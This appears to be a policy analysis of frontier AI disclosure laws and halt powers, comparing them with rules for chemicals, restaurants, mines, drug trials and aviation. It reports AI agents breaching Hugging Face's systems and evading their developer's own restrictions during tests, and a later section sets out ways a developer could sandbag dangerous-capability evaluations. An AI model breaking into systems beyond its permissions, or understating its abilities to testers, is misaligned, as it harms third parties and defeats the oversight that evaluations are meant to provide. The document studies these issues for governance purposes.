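OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and its leadership can override its internal safety advisers. Reviewers for the Index thought this conditional approach had spread to all the developers and encouraged a race to the bottom.

Competition explains these changes better than fear of lawsuits does. The companies made their conditions for pausing depend on their rivals, and California's fines are small compared with what a company would lose by giving up its lead. If that is right, a stricter disclosure law would do little to restore the pause pledges. A power to halt might do more, because a company could accept a pause more easily if an official could impose the same limit on its competitors.

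### How the Hugging Face intrusion became public

Neither SB 53 nor any other frontier AI law brought the July intrusion at Hugging Face to light.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 to 13 July | OpenAI's agents carry out the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose it was |
| 19 July | OpenAI connects suspicious activity in its own systems to its cyber tests |
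| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials and realizes that it is the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 10 August | A California official tells a hearing that the incident was not reportable |

The public first heard of the attack from the victim, in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face had already told the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On the day of the disclosure, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether it had been affected, apparently unaware that its own agents were the attackers. The dates of the attack come from the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. The rest of the sequence comes from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which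 draws on OpenAI's later account.

OpenAI disclosed the incident a day after it understood what had happened, but gave few details at first. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had promised a technical report without saying when it would appear, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. Hugging Face then published an account that ran to 23 pages when printed. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted it with OpenAI's seven bullet points. At that point OpenAI had told the public less than Hugging Face had, even though it had more information. OpenAI published a fuller timeline by early August.

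Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office was supposed to warn the governor about dangerous AI incidents, but because of the threshold it had no right to a report on this one, the best-known of the year.

A broader definition might not have led OpenAI to disclose the incident sooner. If California's 15 days had started when OpenAI identified the incident on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August. The 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow would have ended on 23 July. OpenAI disclosed the incident before both deadlines. A reporting duty could have produced an earlier warning only if the reporting period had started with the unexplained traffic in May.

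Any report to California would also have been confidential, and even legislators may receive such reports with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). Officials might have acted sooner on a confidential report, but the public would still have depended on what the two companies chose to publish.

The strongest argument for a legal duty to disclose is that OpenAI came forward when silence would have been very risky. Its victim was a technically skilled company that had caught the intruder, announced the break-in and called the police. A less skilled victim, such as a hospital, might never have noticed, and a developer has much less reason to disclose harm that the victim doesn't know about. Nobody can count the incidents that stayed secret for that reason.

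Publicity brought out other cases. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic found its own by searching old transcripts, which it might not have done that month without the news from OpenAI. These voluntary disclosures were probably the most useful round of incident reporting in 2026.

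In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wanted developers to monitor for serious incidents while models were still in training or evaluation. OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, but it might not cover what OpenAI's engineers saw in May, when the agents had got around OpenAI's own restrictions. A report at that stage would have been the most valuable.

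### Safer conduct and the first lawsuit

The best evidence of safer conduct would be a company delaying a release or adding a safeguard because a disclosure rule required it or because it didn't want to publish an embarrassing result. No such case stands out in the public record. However, companies rarely explain why they didn't do something, and the confidential summaries of internal risk may contain examples.

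The best-known changes in AI developers' conduct in 2026 had causes other than transparency rules. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release in April because of a dangerous discovery, though no law required it to, and strengthened Fable 5's safeguards in June to get a government export order lifted. OpenAI began to rewrite its safety rules because of an accident involving its agents, according to Constantin. Each of these events changed a company's conduct more than a year of reporting duties appears to have done.

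Disclosure rules may still have helped in ways that are harder to see. An employee who wants more testing can now point out that the company will have to publish the results, and that a false statement about them is illegal. Such arguments could plausibly improve conduct, but researchers would need internal records of decisions from before and after the law to test whether they have, and no company has published such records.

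California has begun enforcement, though perhaps not of SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face attack, then subpoenaed the company for more information about its models' security and risks, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued OpenAI, claiming that the attack happened because the company lacked safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

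State officials had concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report the attack, so a claim under SB 53 would need another basis. Bonta could argue that OpenAI broke its own framework or misled the public about how it managed catastrophic risk. A court would then have to decide how precise a safety promise must be for a company to be in breach of it, the question that the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute raised in February. If the case instead succeeds under an older law, it will show that California can punish a developer after an accident, which it could probably have done without transparency rules.

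## What do disclosure rules and stop powers in other industries show?

The frontier AI laws are too new for anyone to measure their effects properly, but governments have made companies in other industries publish safety information since the 1980s. These rules have sometimes changed what companies do, usually modestly, and they have worked best where somebody with power over the company used the information. When other researchers checked some of the most celebrated findings, they found smaller effects.

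Regulators of mines, drug trials and aircraft can also stop a dangerous activity. They do so routinely in mining and drug trials but rarely in aviation, where they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX too late.

### Toxic chemicals

The best-known disclosure rule is the US Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), which Congress created in 1986 after the chemical disaster in Bhopal, India. Factories must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, but the program sets no limits. Its designers hoped that neighbors, consumers and activists would pressure polluters, according to The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012).

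Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994. Konar and Cohen found in *Information As Regulation* (1997) that the companies whose share prices dropped most on the day the data came out went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industry. For a time, publicity alone seemed enough to make an industry pollute less.

Nobody tracked toxic releases before the TRI began, so there is no earlier trend to compare with. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) approached the question indirectly by studying petroleum refineries, which had reported some of the largest cuts. Their toxic releases fell as they spent more on controlling other air pollutants, which the government already limited, so much of the improvement was a by-product of ordinary regulation. Bui also found that earlier stock-market studies had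 wrongly treated each company's share-price movement as independent evidence, even though every company's data came out on the same day. With that corrected, the effect on petroleum companies' share prices was not statistically significant.

The reports are unreliable, because factories estimate their own releases and the government has checked very few of the estimates. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the large drops that factories reported. For lead and nitric acid, the first digits of the reported figures also did not follow the pattern expected of accurate data. Errors can also exaggerate a danger. ProPublica investigated an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland and found that it was not real.

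Even an accurate total can mislead, because the TRI counts pounds of chemicals regardless of how poisonous they are. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, in *Information Disclosure Policy*, found that when state governments publicized the data, factories released fewer pounds but the risk to health hardly changed. When the government added hundreds of chemicals to the list, large firms cut their overall emissions but not the particularly harmful ones, according to Doshi, Dowell and Toffel.

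*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a law review article, concludes that the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) produced no meaningful reductions in toxic releases and that many reported reductions were changes on paper, such as moving waste off-site. Bui thinks disclosure probably contributed something, but both sources argue that it works mainly through the law. Bui's most likely explanation is that state and local governments used the data to regulate toxic chemicals more strictly.

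Some direct evidence suggests that regulators use such data. Li (2023), in *Bureaucratic response to performance information*, found that officials inspected factories more often under the Clean Air Act once those factories began reporting to the TRI. Inspectors apparently learned something new from the reports, and citizens' complaints did not explain the increase. However, Li's earlier conference version (2019) reported that regulators became less active at such factories, so the result needs confirmation.

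Public access to government records also seems to matter. *Freedom of Information and Corporate Pollution* (Cordis, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) found that toxic emissions fell after states strengthened their freedom of information laws, including in comparisons of paired factories on either side of a state border. By contrast, the state AI laws exempt their most sensitive documents, incident reports and summaries of internal risk, from public records requests.

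### Restaurants and tap water

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card showing their hygiene grade to display in the window. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared restaurants before and after the change, using the different dates on which cities made display compulsory. The cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue before the cards, but afterwards an A brought in 5% more than a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of California.

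Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted grading partly because of that last figure, but later research did not support it. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected more than five times as many hospital records, along with reports of laboratory-confirmed illnesses. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, caused mostly by contaminated eggs, had hit the south of the state a few years before grading began. Illness fell across the region as the outbreak ended. In 1998 salmonella cases dropped by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighboring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades. When Ho and colleagues ran the original analysis as if other southern counties had introduced the cards, they found almost the same "effect".

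Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline was still clear when they compared Los Angeles with central and northern California. They agreed that it was insignificant compared with the rest of southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. That is possible, but the outbreak is a better explanation because illness began falling several years before restaurants posted the first cards.

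Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, but the finding on scores is now weaker because Jin and Leslie had relied on the hospital figures to rule out another explanation, that inspectors might have become more generous once a low grade could hurt a business. The safest conclusion is that customers responded to the grades, but nobody has shown that fewer people fell ill.

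The effect of disclosure also depends on how customers receive the information. *Digitizing Disclosure* tested the effect of posting restaurants' hygiene scores on the review site Yelp in San Francisco. The scores reduced customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones, and a prominent alert for the worst offenders reduced it by another 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second one.

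Disclosure can work even when customers can't switch suppliers, as with household water. Since the late 1990s, US water suppliers have had to send customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 Massachusetts water systems in *The impacts of the "right to know"* and found that larger utilities, which had to mail the report to every home, cut their violations by 30% to 44%. Without the threat of losing customers, the pressure probably came from complaints, local politics or managers' embarrassment. This is one of the most encouraging results for AI disclosure, although the water reports described breaches of fixed legal standards, and the AI laws don't set such standards.

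### Mine safety

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mining companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial reports. The mine safety regulator already published those records on its website, so researchers could measure the effect of giving investors the same facts in a more familiar form.

Hans Christensen and three co-authors compared mines whose owners had to report to the SEC with mines whose owners did not. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, while productivity fell by 0.9%. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* reports that the study covered 151 registered owners and counted citations per hour of inspection, so fewer inspections could not have produced the drop in citations. Mutual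 funds sold more than twice as much of their holdings when a company reported an imminent-danger order to the SEC as when the order appeared only on the mine regulator's website.

Olsen (2020), in *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures*, found no market reaction to coal companies' required safety disclosures, and usually none to an accident that killed one miner. Injuries could still have fallen if managers cared more than investors about bad publicity, but the result casts doubt on the mechanism Christensen's group proposed.

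The timing raises another doubt. In April 2010, three months before Dodd-Frank became law, an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* found that in the second year after a disaster, accident rates fell by 18% to 80% at mines in the same state. Comparing the two groups of mines removes this effect only if both kinds of owner responded equally to the explosion. Upper Big Branch belonged to a large public company, so other public companies may have taken more notice.

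Christensen has since argued against extending this kind of rule. In *Issues to Consider before Mandating ESG Disclosures through Securities Regulation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), he warns that public companies may avoid inherently dangerous mines and leave them to private or foreign owners who don't have to report. The equivalent in AI would be risky work moving to developers below the legal thresholds or beyond the reach of US law.

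Punishment seems to have had a larger effect than publicity. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) found that injuries fell by 20% and productivity by 6% after coal mines received a "flagrant" violation, which could cost up to $220,000. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because a mine with a flagrant violation presumably had more room to improve.

### Clinical trial results

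A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public register, normally within a year of finishing. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that 41% of trials had results posted on time (Cardiac Interventions Today, 2020) and 64% had them posted at all (InSight+). Compliance was not improving, and DeVito and colleagues thought this was probably because regulators didn't enforce the law.

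Reporting was little better in Europe. Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018) found in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* that sponsors had reported results for about half of the 7,274 trials for which they were due.

In the United States, drug companies complied much more often than universities and hospitals, and government-sponsored trials were the least likely to meet the deadline. One plausible explanation is that drug companies need the regulator's approval to sell their products, so they want to stay on good terms with the regulator. A frontier developer that could lose permission to offer a model would have a similar reason to file on time.

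A missing document is the easiest violation to prove. DeVito and colleagues run a public tracker that names each sponsor whose clinical trial results are overdue. A state could similarly name AI developers that are late to publish safety frameworks or transparency reports, without judging how dangerous any model is.

### Plans that companies write for themselves

The safety framework, which a developer writes and must then follow, is a familiar kind of regulation. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the theory in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A government can prescribe a technology, limit the harm a company causes, or require the company to plan how it will reduce that harm. Prescribing a technology works when one method suits all companies, and limits work when officials can measure the harm. Planning rules make most sense when companies differ and the harm is hard to measure,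 because each company knows its own operations best. Food processors, for example, must identify where contamination could enter their production line and decide how to control it.

The case for planning rules applies well to frontier AI. But when officials can't easily measure the harm, they also can't easily tell a serious plan from an empty one, and a company may prefer an empty plan if safety costs it money.

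The best measurement of such rules is Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007). Fourteen states had required factories to write plans for reducing toxic pollution, though some of them, including Massachusetts, did not require factories to carry out the plans. Bennear compared about 31,000 factories across the country and found that those covered by planning laws cut their reported releases by roughly 30% more than the others. The difference faded about six years after a state passed its law.

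That is a large gain from paperwork, and the most natural explanation is that planning made managers notice waste they could avoid cheaply. But the figures come from the Toxics Release Inventory and share its weaknesses, and the states that passed these laws may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The effect may also be smaller in AI, because a developer loses money by delaying a model, while a factory often saves money by wasting less of a chemical. The safety frameworks are evidence of this, since four leading developers weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. However, SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, which is more than Massachusetts required of its factories.

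### How often regulators stop things

Three US powers to stop a dangerous activity show how differently such a power can work.

| | Mine withdrawal order | Clinical hold | Aircraft grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A federal inspector on the spot | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
| Trigger | A condition that could kill or seriously injure someone before anyone can fix it | Unreasonable and significant risk to participants, or too little information to judge the risk | An unsafe condition that requires emergency action |
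| Frequency | Routine | About 9% of new applications in 2013 | A few aircraft types, including the DC-10 in 1979 and the Boeing 787 in 2013 |
| How it ends | An inspector finds that the danger is over | The FDA accepts the sponsor's answers | The FAA approves a repair or redesign |

Mining law defines imminent danger better than the FRONTIER Act does, because the Act's term, "present or impending" risk, is very vague. Mining law compares how soon the harm could occur with how long it would take to remove the cause. Applied to AI, this test would allow a halt if a model could plausibly cause a catastrophe before its developer could install a working safeguard.

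An inspector who finds such a danger orders everyone out of the affected area except the people needed to fix it. The mine's operator can later challenge the order before an independent commission. Inspectors make mistakes. According to a critical trade article on Mondaq, the regulator later reduces or cancels a substantial proportion of its enforcement actions, but companies must still disclose the original violations to investors. An AI developer could likewise suffer lasting damage to its reputation even if its model turned out to be safe.

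Even frequent use of the power didn't prevent the disaster at Upper Big Branch. In 2009 inspectors ordered miners out of parts of the mine 48 times, mostly for repeated serious violations, and each time work resumed after a repair. Federal law allowed much tougher treatment of mines with a pattern of violations, but a computer error left this mine off the list of candidates, as BTW Media recounts. Officials dealt with each hazard separately and never stopped the whole mine. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by restricting one model after another without dealing with the company that developed them.

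Clinical holds are the closest match to the proposed powers over AI. A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends the FDA its plan and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. The agency can also stop a trial already under way, by telephone if necessary, and must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. The company then answers the FDA's concerns, and the agency has 30 days to respond, but the hold has no expiry date. *Investigational New Drug applications* (Larissa Lapteva and Anne Pariser, 2016) is the source of the 9% figure.

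The most useful feature of this system is that the FDA can stop a trial because the company hasn't supplied enough information to assess the risk. This ties disclosure to the power to halt, since a company that submits a vague plan can't start. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has no such rule. The Secretary of Commerce must find an imminent catastrophic risk before acting, so a developer that knew little about its model would be harder to stop than one that had tested it thoroughly. Anthropic's June framework came closer to the FDA's approach, since it would let an agency act when required documents were missing.

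FDA holds apply only to research. To sell the drug, the company needs approval, which is a form of licensing. The FDA uses the lighter hold regime for trials, where a few hundred volunteers have agreed to take a risk, and the stricter licensing regime for sales, where millions of patients may take the drug. AI proposals tend to apply the same regime to internal use and public release.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

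The 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on a manufacturer for safety evidence. The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf. The plane had new software that could push its nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who set the pilot training requirements did not know about the change. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials.

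A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 after a sensor failed. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and told airlines to remind pilots how to respond to such a failure. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way. The two crashes killed 346 people.

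China grounded the plane the next day, and many other countries followed. The FAA said it had no basis for doing so, then grounded the fleet on 13 March, when satellite data and wreckage linked the two crashes. The order took effect immediately and lasted 20 months, until the FAA had approved new software and pilot training.

The FAA already had every legal power it needed after the first crash, and its own estimate of the danger was alarming. But it understood the software poorly, and it accepted a known risk while the manufacturer worked on a repair. The kind of statute that would let officials halt an AI model would not have solved either problem. The remedy for the first is evidence that doesn't come through the developer. For the second, it would have helped to decide beforehand what level of estimated risk would ground the plane.

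Foreign regulators also mattered. They were right to act, though they had less information than the FAA. The European Commission might similarly be the first to suspend a model that runs on American servers, even if officials in Washington saw no reason to act.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Disclosure worked best when the people who received the information could act on it. Diners could choose another restaurant, and state officials could tighten a pollution rule. AI customers can switch models, but they have little reason to do so over catastrophic risk because most of the victims would be other people. Bui pointed out that pollution has the same problem, since a factory's emissions rarely affect the people who buy its products. The main users of AI safety documents will therefore have to be regulators, insurers and courts. There are so few frontier developers that a small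 office could read every safety framework closely, which would be impossible with tens of thousands of restaurants.

The successful rules also used measures that readers could compare, such as a letter grade or the number of violations. Frontier developers choose their own tests and thresholds, so two companies' reports may not be comparable. A public body such as CAISI could run the same tests on every model. It would have to choose them carefully, because experience with the TRI, which counts pounds of chemicals, suggests that companies will improve whatever the regulator measures, even if the greatest danger lies elsewhere.

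Frequent feedback is the condition that frontier AI meets least well. Los Angeles inspected each restaurant about twice a year, and mines report injuries every quarter. Catastrophes are so rare that a developer can go for years without learning whether its precautions work. Their rarity also makes the effect of disclosure hard to study. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues noted that a few outbreaks caused most hospital admissions for foodborne illness, so even well-designed studies could easily miss a large effect of grading. Los Angeles still had about 213 salmonella admissions a year to study. With no AI catastrophes to count, nobody will be able to show statistically that disclosure prevents them.

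Regulators could instead learn from near misses, such as break-ins and escapes from test environments, which happen much more often than disasters. They would need reports of incidents that injured nobody, but the state laws leave out most of these. They would also need the reports quickly, because a frontier model may be obsolete within months. A report that arrived a year late, as many clinical trial results do, would describe a product that few people still use. The 737 MAX, by contrast, stayed in service for years with the same basic design, so evidence from one crash applied to every other plane of that model.

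The last condition is a credible sanction. The clinical trial register set a clear duty and a fixed deadline but had almost no enforcement, and most results were reported late or never. California's maximum fine of $1 million is small compared with the revenue from a leading model. Losing the right to offer the model would matter far more, which is the best argument from other industries for combining disclosure rules with a power to halt deployment.

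No study has tested that combination. The nearest evidence concerns an American law that requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their projects. If the effects look significant, the agency must write a much longer and more expensive statement. According to *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, agencies now often change a project early to avoid the full statement. A developer might likewise add a safeguard before its verifier finished a report that could lead to a halt. It might also change its reporting without changing its practices, as some factories did under the TRI.

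## Would the threat of a halt make developers less candid?

A regulator with the power to halt a model would rely heavily on tests run by the developer, who would lose money if the results looked bad. The threat of a halt makes developers file their documents on time, but it could therefore also make them disclose less in them. A developer might test less, choose weak tests, or describe the results too vaguely for anyone to act on them.

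Nobody has measured how strong this effect would be in frontier AI. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulation of how developers and evaluators respond to one another. It lists, as a question the simulation could address, whether disclosure laws reduce gaming, but does not work through it.

### How to fail a test on purpose

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways a company could "sandbag", or deliberately understate a model's dangerous abilities. It could put little effort into drawing out an ability, skip the relevant tests, or withhold the main results. It could also give outside testers a weaker version of the model, or one trained to refuse their requests.

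Several of these methods don't involve a lie. If a developer gives its model three attempts at a hacking task and no tools, it can truthfully report that the model failed, even if the same model would have succeeded with a hundred attempts. Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a transparency report must cover each risk assessment the developer conducted under its framework, so a test it never ran would not appear. The bill's ban on false statements covers only misstatements and false impressions that the developer "knowingly" makes in that report.

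A developer is much more tempted to withhold information after a bad result than before the test. In the invented example used to explain the case for a power to halt, a new model has a 0.5% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, and a halt prevents the harm but costs $2 billion. A good test leads to a halt in about 5.4% of releases. If the developer bears the whole cost of a halt, agreeing to run the test costs it about $0.11 billion on average, but hiding a warning after the test saves it the full $2 billion. It is therefore much easier to get developers to commit to testing and publication before anyone knows the result.

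A power to halt also gives developers some reason to test well, because a company with strong evidence about its safeguards can argue for a narrower order or an earlier end to one, as Anthropic did in June. That halt did not stop Anthropic from publishing bad news. Over the next two months, it disclosed its models' break-ins and raised its own estimate of the risk from misalignment. But this is one company, and no official was threatening a halt over either disclosure.

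### Why silence doesn't give a developer away

In theory, a regulator could treat silence as bad news. Suppose everyone knows that five developers have run the same test and that each can prove its score. The developer with the safest model publishes, because otherwise outsiders would assume that its model was only average. The other four now look worse as a group, so the safest of them publishes too. This continues until only the developer with the most dangerous model is silent, and outsiders can infer that its score is the worst. Economists call this unraveling. If it worked for frontier AI, the law would hardly need to require disclosure.

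Outsiders can infer a hidden warning from a developer's silence only if they know the developer ran the test. Suppose the test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and developers publish every pass and hide every warning. If all of them have run the test, a silent developer's model has a 7.4% chance of being dangerous. A halt is worthwhile when that chance is above 2%, so the regulator should halt the model's deployment.

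If half of the developers never ran the test, most silent developers have no warning to hide, and the chance that a silent developer's model is dangerous falls to about 0.9%. The regulator should then leave silent developers alone, including those that are hiding a warning. With these numbers, hiding a warning works once about a sixth of models go untested.

Vague writing also makes it hard to tell careful companies from careless ones, because both can use the same words. A law can make omissions somewhat informative again by requiring developers to list the tests they ran and by treating a missing test as grounds for a halt, as the FDA does when a drug company submits too little information. But such a list wouldn't show how hard the developer tried to find problems.

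### What a weaker test costs

In the same example, the test's value depends heavily on that effort. False alarms cost about $0.10 billion per release, because the test flags 5% of safe models and each halt costs $2 billion. The benefit comes only from catching dangerous models, and each extra ten percentage points in the catch rate adds about $0.05 billion.

| Dangerous models the test catches | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Saving per release |
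|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.4% | about $0.29 billion |
| 40% | 3.9% | about $0.10 billion |
| 20% | 2.0% | about zero |
| 10% | 1.0% | a loss of about $0.05 billion |

Halving the catch rate therefore removes about two-thirds of the saving. If the catch rate is below about 20%, a regulator that acts on the test's warnings does more harm than one with no power. A regulator that knew the catch rate was that low would ignore the warnings, but it may not know. Only five in a thousand models in the example are dangerous, so years could pass before anyone noticed that the test was missing them.

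The table assumes that a weaker test raises as many false alarms as before. A developer that wanted to avoid halts would gain little from such a test, because about 5.2% of its releases would still face a halt. It would prefer a test that rarely flagged anything. If the test caught 40% of dangerous models and wrongly flagged only 2.5% of safe ones, the saving would fall by half, to about $0.15 billion. Deliberate sandbagging is more likely to reduce the benefit of the power to halt than to make that power harmful. The power would be harmful if the test both missed many dangerous models and wrongly flagged many safe ones, which could happen without any sandbagging if the regulator chose a bad benchmark.

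### Pilots who admit mistakes

Aviation has had the same problem for decades, because a pilot who reports a mistake may lose the right to fly. From 1968 to 1971, the FAA ran a system for reporting near misses between aircraft. It offered immunity to people who filed reports for about a year, then withdrew it. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), the number of reports then fell so far that the system became useless.

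The FAA tried again in 1975, after a TWA airliner crashed in Virginia and killed 92 people. Pilots' groups stayed away, partly because they believed the agency had manipulated or left out data from an earlier study. In 1976 the FAA arranged for reports to go to NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, and the number of reports rose about tenfold. Eisenbraun attributes much of the increase to immunity from penalties. But the FAA seems to have offered to waive penalties in 1975 as well, so trust in NASA may have mattered just as much.

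NASA removes names and other identifying details before it passes on what it learns, unless a report describes a crime or an accident. In one case, NASA received two reports that controllers near Las Vegas had directed pilots to fly at 3,500 feet in areas where that might be too low to clear the terrain. It alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures.

In 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, but immunity blocked another 116. A congressman replied that more than a quarter of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA didn't check with NASA in time. At least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have broken a rule. In 1979 the agency narrowed the immunity so that a report protected only the person who filed it, rather than everyone involved in the incident.

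The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) gives the current terms for immunity. A pilot escapes a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the FAA had found no other violation in the previous five years. The FAA may still record the violation. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or signs of incompetence.

This trust can easily break down, as it has in other aviation programs. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that disputes between airlines and their pilots had shut down pilot reporting programs at four US carriers, one of them for more than two years. At American Airlines, the pilots' union accused the company of using reports to discipline captains, according to NBC DFW. In *Implementation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2020), the European Commission attributed more and better reports to a law that protects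 the people who file them, though the Commission was reviewing its own legislation.

Immunity works for pilots because officials can fix a hazard without punishing the person who reported it. This is harder in frontier AI because a developer with immunity from fines would still fear that fixing the hazard could mean taking its model off the market.

### Companies that report themselves

A closer comparison is an FAA program that lets airlines, rather than individual employees, disclose their own violations without a civil penalty. The airline must report the violation before the agency learns of it another way, stop it immediately, and plan a lasting fix. Nearly all large US carriers take part.

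The weak point has been follow-up after disclosure. In 2008 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA had let a major airline repeatedly disclose breaches of mandatory safety directives without making sure it fixed the cause. A later audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Further Actions Are Needed to Improve FAA's Oversight* (2014), examined 110 disclosures and found no details of a follow-up inspection in 77 of them. One new inspector accepted three reports from an airline that had flown with too few flight attendants, and only then realized that the FAA had already accepted nine similar ones. Leniency had encouraged airlines to disclose violations, but the agency often couldn't show that they had become safer.

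The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered companies a similar deal since 1995. Its policy reduces or waives penalties for those that find, disclose and correct their own violations. The policy doesn't cover repeat violations, or those that caused serious harm or may have created an imminent and substantial danger. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reports that nearly 3,500 facilities used it between 1997 and 2003.

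That last exclusion is sensible, but it removes the incentive to disclose where the information matters most. Earlier research that Toffel and Short cite suggests that companies don't use the policy for significant violations because doing so would hurt them more than it helped. Many disclosures were about paperwork, such as a missing report on chemical emissions. The studies Toffel and Short review also found that companies were most likely to disclose violations when they feared getting caught, for instance after a recent inspection, though other research has found no such link.

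In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that firms which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. However, a 2008 version of the work found strong evidence of fewer toxic releases among facilities with clean records, but not among those with worse histories. Likewise, a careful AI developer that reports a problem may deserve more trust afterwards, but a careless one shouldn't gain trust merely by filing a report.

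### Stronger tests and larger fines

The most direct remedy is for someone other than the developer to set the minimum tests and the effort put into them. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary for AI Security write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and for verifiers' assessments. Useful rules would specify how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use, and how much computing power the testers use. An official could also check how often a test detects a dangerous ability by running it on a model known to have that ability.

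Testers also need proof that the model they evaluate is the one the developer releases. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks how developers could set up audit trails to show this. For example, a developer could record a digital fingerprint of the weights before testing, and a verifier could compare it with the fingerprint of the released version. This would reveal whether the model had been swapped, but not whether the testing was thorough.

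Fines would have to be much larger to deter concealment. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that lied in a transparency report could owe up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. A lie would have to continue for 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, before the fines equaled the $2 billion cost of a halt. Frontier models rarely stay on the market that long. If only one concealment in four were discovered, the fine would have to be $8 billion to remove the expected gain. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide revenue comes closer, but it reaches $2 billion only for a company with revenue of about $67 billion.

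The threat of prison may deter executives from lying more than a fine on the company would, and knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime. But neither penalty does much to discourage vague statements. Very harsh penalties might even encourage them, since a company's lawyers would advise against saying anything that could later prove wrong.

### Keeping learning apart from punishment

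NASA's role suggests sending some AI reports to a body that can't halt deployment. That body could collect reports of near misses, failed safeguards and flawed tests, then publish the lessons without naming the company, though readers might guess which company it was.

The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department both collect incident reports and decide whether to halt a model. Developers would send the reports confidentially to the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary must consult before ordering a halt. The bill limits access to staff who need the information, but it doesn't bar the department from using a report as grounds for a halt.

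It also shouldn't forbid that in every case, because no government could promise to ignore a report that a model was about to help someone release a pathogen. A workable rule would exempt prompt reports of less urgent problems from fines and require that evidence of imminent danger be passed to the Secretary, much as NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents. Developers would still have a reason to describe an urgent problem as a minor one, so someone would have to check a sample of the reports.

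### Employees who speak up

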